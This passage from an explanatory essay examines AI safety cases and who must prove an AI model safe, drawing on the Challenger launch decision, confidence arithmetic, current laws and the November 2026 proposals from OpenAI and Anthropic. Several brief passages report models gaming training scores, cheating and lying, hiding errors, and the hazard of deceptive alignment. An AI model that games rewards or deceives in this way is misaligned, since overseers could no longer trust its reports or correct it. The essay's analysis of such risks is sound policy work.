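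Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in AISI's cyber template, which gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two. In the hospital example, this would mean citing the 300 failed attempts as direct evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet. The reader would not be told why failure at known tasks rules out success at new ones, which is the weakest inference in the argument.

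Their third complaint is that Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which leaves it unclear whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once somebody can foresee thousands of deaths. Engineers in other fields would record the hazard first and then assess how likely and how severe the harm is.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases, which the Ministry of Defence had rejected, were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This objection is partly about terminology, because Haddon-Cave only wanted to rename the safety case, while Clymer and colleagues want a second document that argues against it. The second document would directly address the problem of confirmation bias that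 Leveson raised.

Feakins and colleagues outline their own safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazardous events: the model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer has to argue that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and supply evidence for each control.

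A safety case about weapons can begin with the training data, which contains relevant knowledge. Developers can't remove all of that knowledge because there is too much data. They can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly, so they add further training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a "risk owner", someone responsible for the system, then has to decide openly whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

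This record would let a later reviewer see which risks the company knew about and who accepted them. But the outline takes its evidence from published research on various models instead of one real system, so it doesn't show that anybody could complete such a case. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an engineer can calculate fairly well what a thicker wing spar will do, but nobody can predict in the same way how a change in training data will alter a model's aims.

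Their treatment of extreme harm is less convincing. They accept that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the severity seem infinite, and suggest that the ALARP principle solves this. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, so under ALARP the developer could never stop reducing it. Society would still have to decide what chance of catastrophe it will tolerate.

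Developers have moved partway towards these critics' position. Anthropic's third claim uses evidence about how it trained its models, and OpenAI's September guidelines are about training. But both companies spread this material over risk reports, system cards and separate posts, so readers have to assemble the through-life argument themselves.

### Confidence and short timelines

Even if an argument is complete, reviewers must still decide how much confidence to place in it. Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an inability argument about cyberattacks, but doubted that it could give an absolute figure for confidence. One reason for such doubts is that small uncertainties add up. The inability argument of Clymer and colleagues has six premises. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. To keep that chance below 0.1%,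 she could allow each premise only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being false, and nobody can be that sure that a red team has matched every attacker. The risk of catastrophe may be much lower than the chance of a false premise, since a false premise doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the argument alone can't show that it is.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks the format has bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. But a company in a hurry may still collect only the evidence that helps its case.

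Paul Christiano gave a technical reason for doubt in a series of lectures in 2026, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes evidence that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks developers can't yet count on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, nobody can currently make a strong trustworthiness argument for a very capable model, however well they structure it.

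OpenAI argues in its defence that AI can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. AI models also lack the long service record that earlier designs provide for a new airliner. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, so none had time to build a comparable record before its successor arrived. These points explain well why the documents are weak, but they don't make the models any safer, and the companies choose how quickly to replace their models.

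The two sides differ on what would be sufficient. Feakins and colleagues want a continuous record showing that the developer has removed or reduced each hazard and that a named person has accepted what remains, but don't insist on a number. Clymer and colleagues would let a developer go ahead if an evaluator put the probability of catastrophe below a threshold, as long as auditors could withdraw the approval when new evidence appeared. OpenAI's guidelines would allow a training run once the responsible managers had reviewed its safety case and none had vetoed it. No safety case would currently satisfy Christiano, who thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they need to.

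## Who must prove what, and to what standard

When reviewers can't agree whether a system is safe, somebody still has to decide whether to use it. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's last launch, the burden unexpectedly fell on engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets.

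Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly after ignition. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had got past a seal. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

Thiokol's evidence against launching was thin, as testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the used boosters and found much more soot behind the seals after the 53°F flight than after others. But a launch at 75°F had also left some soot, and when asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation not to launch, but added that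 he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The next morning a booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

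Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that this time they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund told the commission that "the roles kind of switched" and that he should have noticed.

No evidence could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, the former Thiokol manager Brian Russell similarly complains that he and his colleagues would have had to show that the joint was going to fail, when all they could say was that the risk was much higher. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic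 joint failure at 31°F was about 13%. A risk that high is an excellent reason to wait for a warmer day, but it is far from proof that the launch will fail.

NASA's managers had known about the damaged seals for years and had a written rationale for flying anyway. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, thought the new data didn't change that rationale. In effect, each earlier decision to fly had made flying the default, so anyone who objected had to overturn it. The Nimrod's 30 years of service had a similar effect on the people who wrote its safety case.

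### One test, two decisions

Suppose the law allows an AI model to do something dangerous in at most 1% of uses, and the model does it in 2 of 315 test runs. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.6%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, and critics can say with the same confidence that it is above 0.1%.

The rate could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 2%, so neither side can prove that it is above or below 1%. Even if the two sides agree on every number, the developer may release the model if critics must show that the rate exceeds 1%, but the model stays in the laboratory if the developer must show that the rate is below 1%.

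Whether the developer passes also depends on the standard of proof. From the same two failures, it can claim a failure rate below 1% with about 61% confidence, which would meet a 60% requirement but not a 95% one.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. If the model kept failing at the same rate, about 2,200 runs would bring the developer's upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. A developer that bears the burden has a reason to pay for those runs. If the critics bear it, the developer gains nothing from more tests and might prefer not to know the result, while the critics may have no access to the model. If nobody tests the model, it can be released when the critics bear the burden but not when the developer does.

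How strict the standard should be depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let R be the cost of releasing an unsafe system and D the cost of holding back a safe one, and let q be the probability that the system is safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)·R, and holding it back has an expected cost of q·D. Releasing is the better choice if

q > R / (R + D)

If wrongly releasing a system is as bad as wrongly delaying it, the system only needs to be more likely safe than not, which resembles the standard in most civil cases. If a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, the decision-maker should be 99% sure the system is safe. Similarly, criminal courts demand strong proof because most people think convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

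### What the law asks now

Existing rules for cars and AI models differ on both the burden and the standard.

| Rule | What the company must do | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Certify its own vehicles as meeting federal standards | It may not certify if it has "reason to know" that the certificate is false | In force since the 1960s |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Satisfy the government before it authorises a self-driving car | Safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" | The government plans to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027 |
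| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Present a safety case, pass an audit and tests, and monitor vehicles in service | No "unreasonable risk" | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
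| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of these standards tests how well software drives. NHTSA, the regulator, can force a recall only if it finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, so a car stays on the road if nobody knows whether its driving software is safe.

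States can reverse this burden of proof. California requires a permit for driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then had to satisfy the state's motor vehicle department before it could run driverless cars there again, which it never did.

Britain's Act puts the burden of proof on the company from the start, so a car with inconclusive evidence should not get authorisation. But the standard of "careful and competent" driving is less definite than it sounds, because nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. Police and insurers don't record how carefully people drive when nothing goes wrong. The Act leaves ministers to publish safety principles that turn the phrase into something an assessor can apply. Those principles are also meant to make Britain's roads safer overall,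 which a fleet could fail to do if it drove well but greatly increased traffic.

UN negotiators drafted the new rules in two versions, one for each of two treaties. Under one treaty, a government authority has to approve a vehicle before sale. The other is open to countries that rely on self-certification, like the United States. A German authority might therefore have to accept a safety case before the vehicle is sold, while an American manufacturer might have to produce the same safety case only if the regulator asks for it.

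The EU's AI Act assigns the burden of proof differently depending on the question. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and the developer can avoid the extra duties only by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it isn't. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in the stricter category. But the developer doesn't need anyone to agree that the model is safe before releasing it. The European Commission can ask for information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the Commission has to take the initiative. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves.

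California's law requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's attorney general must prove any violation, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company with a lenient framework can comply without showing that its model is safe. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for this law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He reads the first as written for the law and the second as the one "for real". New York's legislature came closer to setting a standard of safety in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden releases that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor's amendments removed that clause.

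### Consensus first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

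The statement puts the whole burden on those who want to build superintelligence, and the standard is agreement among experts rather than any particular test. It leaves open which scientists count, how many of them may disagree, and what evidence should persuade them. Mathematicians reach a consensus on a proof by checking it and using it for years, as De Millo and colleagues described, but these experts would have to agree about a system before anybody had built it. They could probably do so only if researchers first learned to predict the behavior of much weaker systems and then saw those predictions come true several times.

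### The proposals of 30 November 2026

OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published competing plans on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. It would measure capability using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A score of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

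Perplexity might determine when the proof is due, but not what it should contain. The criteria for the first threshold would concern monitoring, which has become harder as models have grown more capable, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much misbehaviour developers would have to catch, or with what confidence. Its September guidelines named the managers who could veto a training run inside the company. Its November proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether developers meet the standards, though OpenAI admits that applying them will take "some degree of judgment".

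The measure has problems too. The Greek news site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

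Some of this may come later. According to Anews, Pachocki called on 22 November for developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. Such an agreement would be a real standard. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Sam Altman describes the plan as "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

Amodei's plan has more machinery. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines five principles for American legislation:

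- risk assessments, for training and internal use as well as for release
- testing and auditing by government bodies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside each company with employee-like access
- a waiting period before a powerful new model may help to improve its successors
- a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards.

The government could block a model it considered unsafe. InfoCom reports that the government could also stop a model's training or use if the model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

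How safe is safe enough also remains open here. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he gives no figure. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June he had called for government power to block models that miss "high standards of safety", with aviation as his example. Aviation's software guidance, DO-178, sets no failure rate, so it doesn't provide a figure either.

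It is also unclear who would lose if a test were inconclusive. The government bears the burden of proof if it must find a model unsafe before blocking it, and the developer bears it if the government must block every model not shown to be safe. Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, points to a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Such a rule would put the burden on the government and set a standard almost as hard to meet as the one Thiokol's engineers faced. Bullock likes the essay but wants Anthropic to support a bill that matches it.

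The waiting period doesn't require proof of safety, since it ends on a set date regardless of what evaluators find. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will start with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait gives evaluators time to find problems, but a company could let it pass, learn nothing and carry on.

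Amodei would leave existing liability law in place, so obeying the new rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. In most such cases, the injured person would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and could do so only after the harm had occurred.

### The Casar–Sanders bill

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, so no evidence of safety would be sufficient. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. When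 Sanders and Casar presented the bill in September, it had no number yet and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

For advanced AI short of superintelligence, the developer clearly bears the burden of proof, but the new department would have to decide how safe a model must be. Much also depends on where the permanent ban begins. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the time the bill was presented, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.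 One could argue that existing models already meet the first definition, but the second is harder to meet. Neither definition settles who must show whether the ban covers a model.

The bill would also ban models with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, this ban might cover models already in use, since researchers have repeatedly found them withholding information or hiding errors. If the department instead banned only models that deceive people often, or about important things, it would need to set a numerical limit, and developers would need a way to show that their models were below it.

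Casar defends mandatory rules by saying that companies don't set their own tolerance for risk in any other industry. He is mostly right, although American makers of self-driving cars come close to setting their own.

### Is an impossible standard a ban?

If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, requiring developers to prove safety would ban every advanced model, and requiring critics to prove danger would permit every one. Opponents of strict rules conclude that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project start from the same premise but argue, as Common Dreams reports, that regulators who judge models case by case would end up giving dangerous ones a "stamp of approval".

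The premise is too strong for today's weaker models, because an inability argument can still work for them. It is closer to the truth for the most capable models, as Christiano's doubts suggest. Besides approving or refusing a system outright, a regulator can approve limited use, such as by a few customers for three months under close monitoring, for which weaker evidence is enough. Thiokol's first recommendation was of this kind, since it ruled out only launches in the cold.

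Legislators who want a ban can say so, as Sanders and Casar do. That seems more honest than setting a standard they know nobody can meet, and it lets the public debate the ban directly.

Another worry is that the largest companies will write the safety tests they have to pass. OpenAI proposes a measure that it already uses internally, and Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a bill that its own industry had drafted. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company couldn't game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Strict rules can also keep out smaller competitors, which can't afford large compliance teams. To prevent this, Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's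 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Developers will have to supply most of the evidence whoever writes the rules, because they hold the training records, the internal transcripts and the models. For the same reason, courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party that has the facts. Lawmakers can require developers to produce the evidence and let someone else set the pass mark before the results arrive. In September OpenAI said that international standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The strictness of those definitions would depend on who sits on the committee that writes them.

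### Delay and irreversible harm

Waiting for proof can do harm, as RAND's model of early and late releases of self-driving cars showed, but so can setting a standard too early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that rules written while the risks are poorly understood may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that mature research on those risks could easily take decades. He proposes that companies adopt rough safety rules quickly and keep revising them, much as they do with products. Critics would then do better to check how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions than to fault the first version for lacking rigour.

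This makes sense as long as everybody survives the mistakes. A robotaxi company can take its fleet off the road the same day, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. In the formula, irreversible harm makes R larger and so raises the required probability of safety. OpenAI appears to accept this when it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. But if R is infinite, q has to be exactly 1, which no evidence can establish, so this argument has the same problem as ALARP does with human extinction.

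The harm from delay (D) also varies. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This makes D large for a country that stops alone but much smaller if its rivals stop too, so the same evidence could justify a release in the first case and not in the second. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The Casar–Sanders bill would direct the American government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but its domestic pause wouldn't depend on them.
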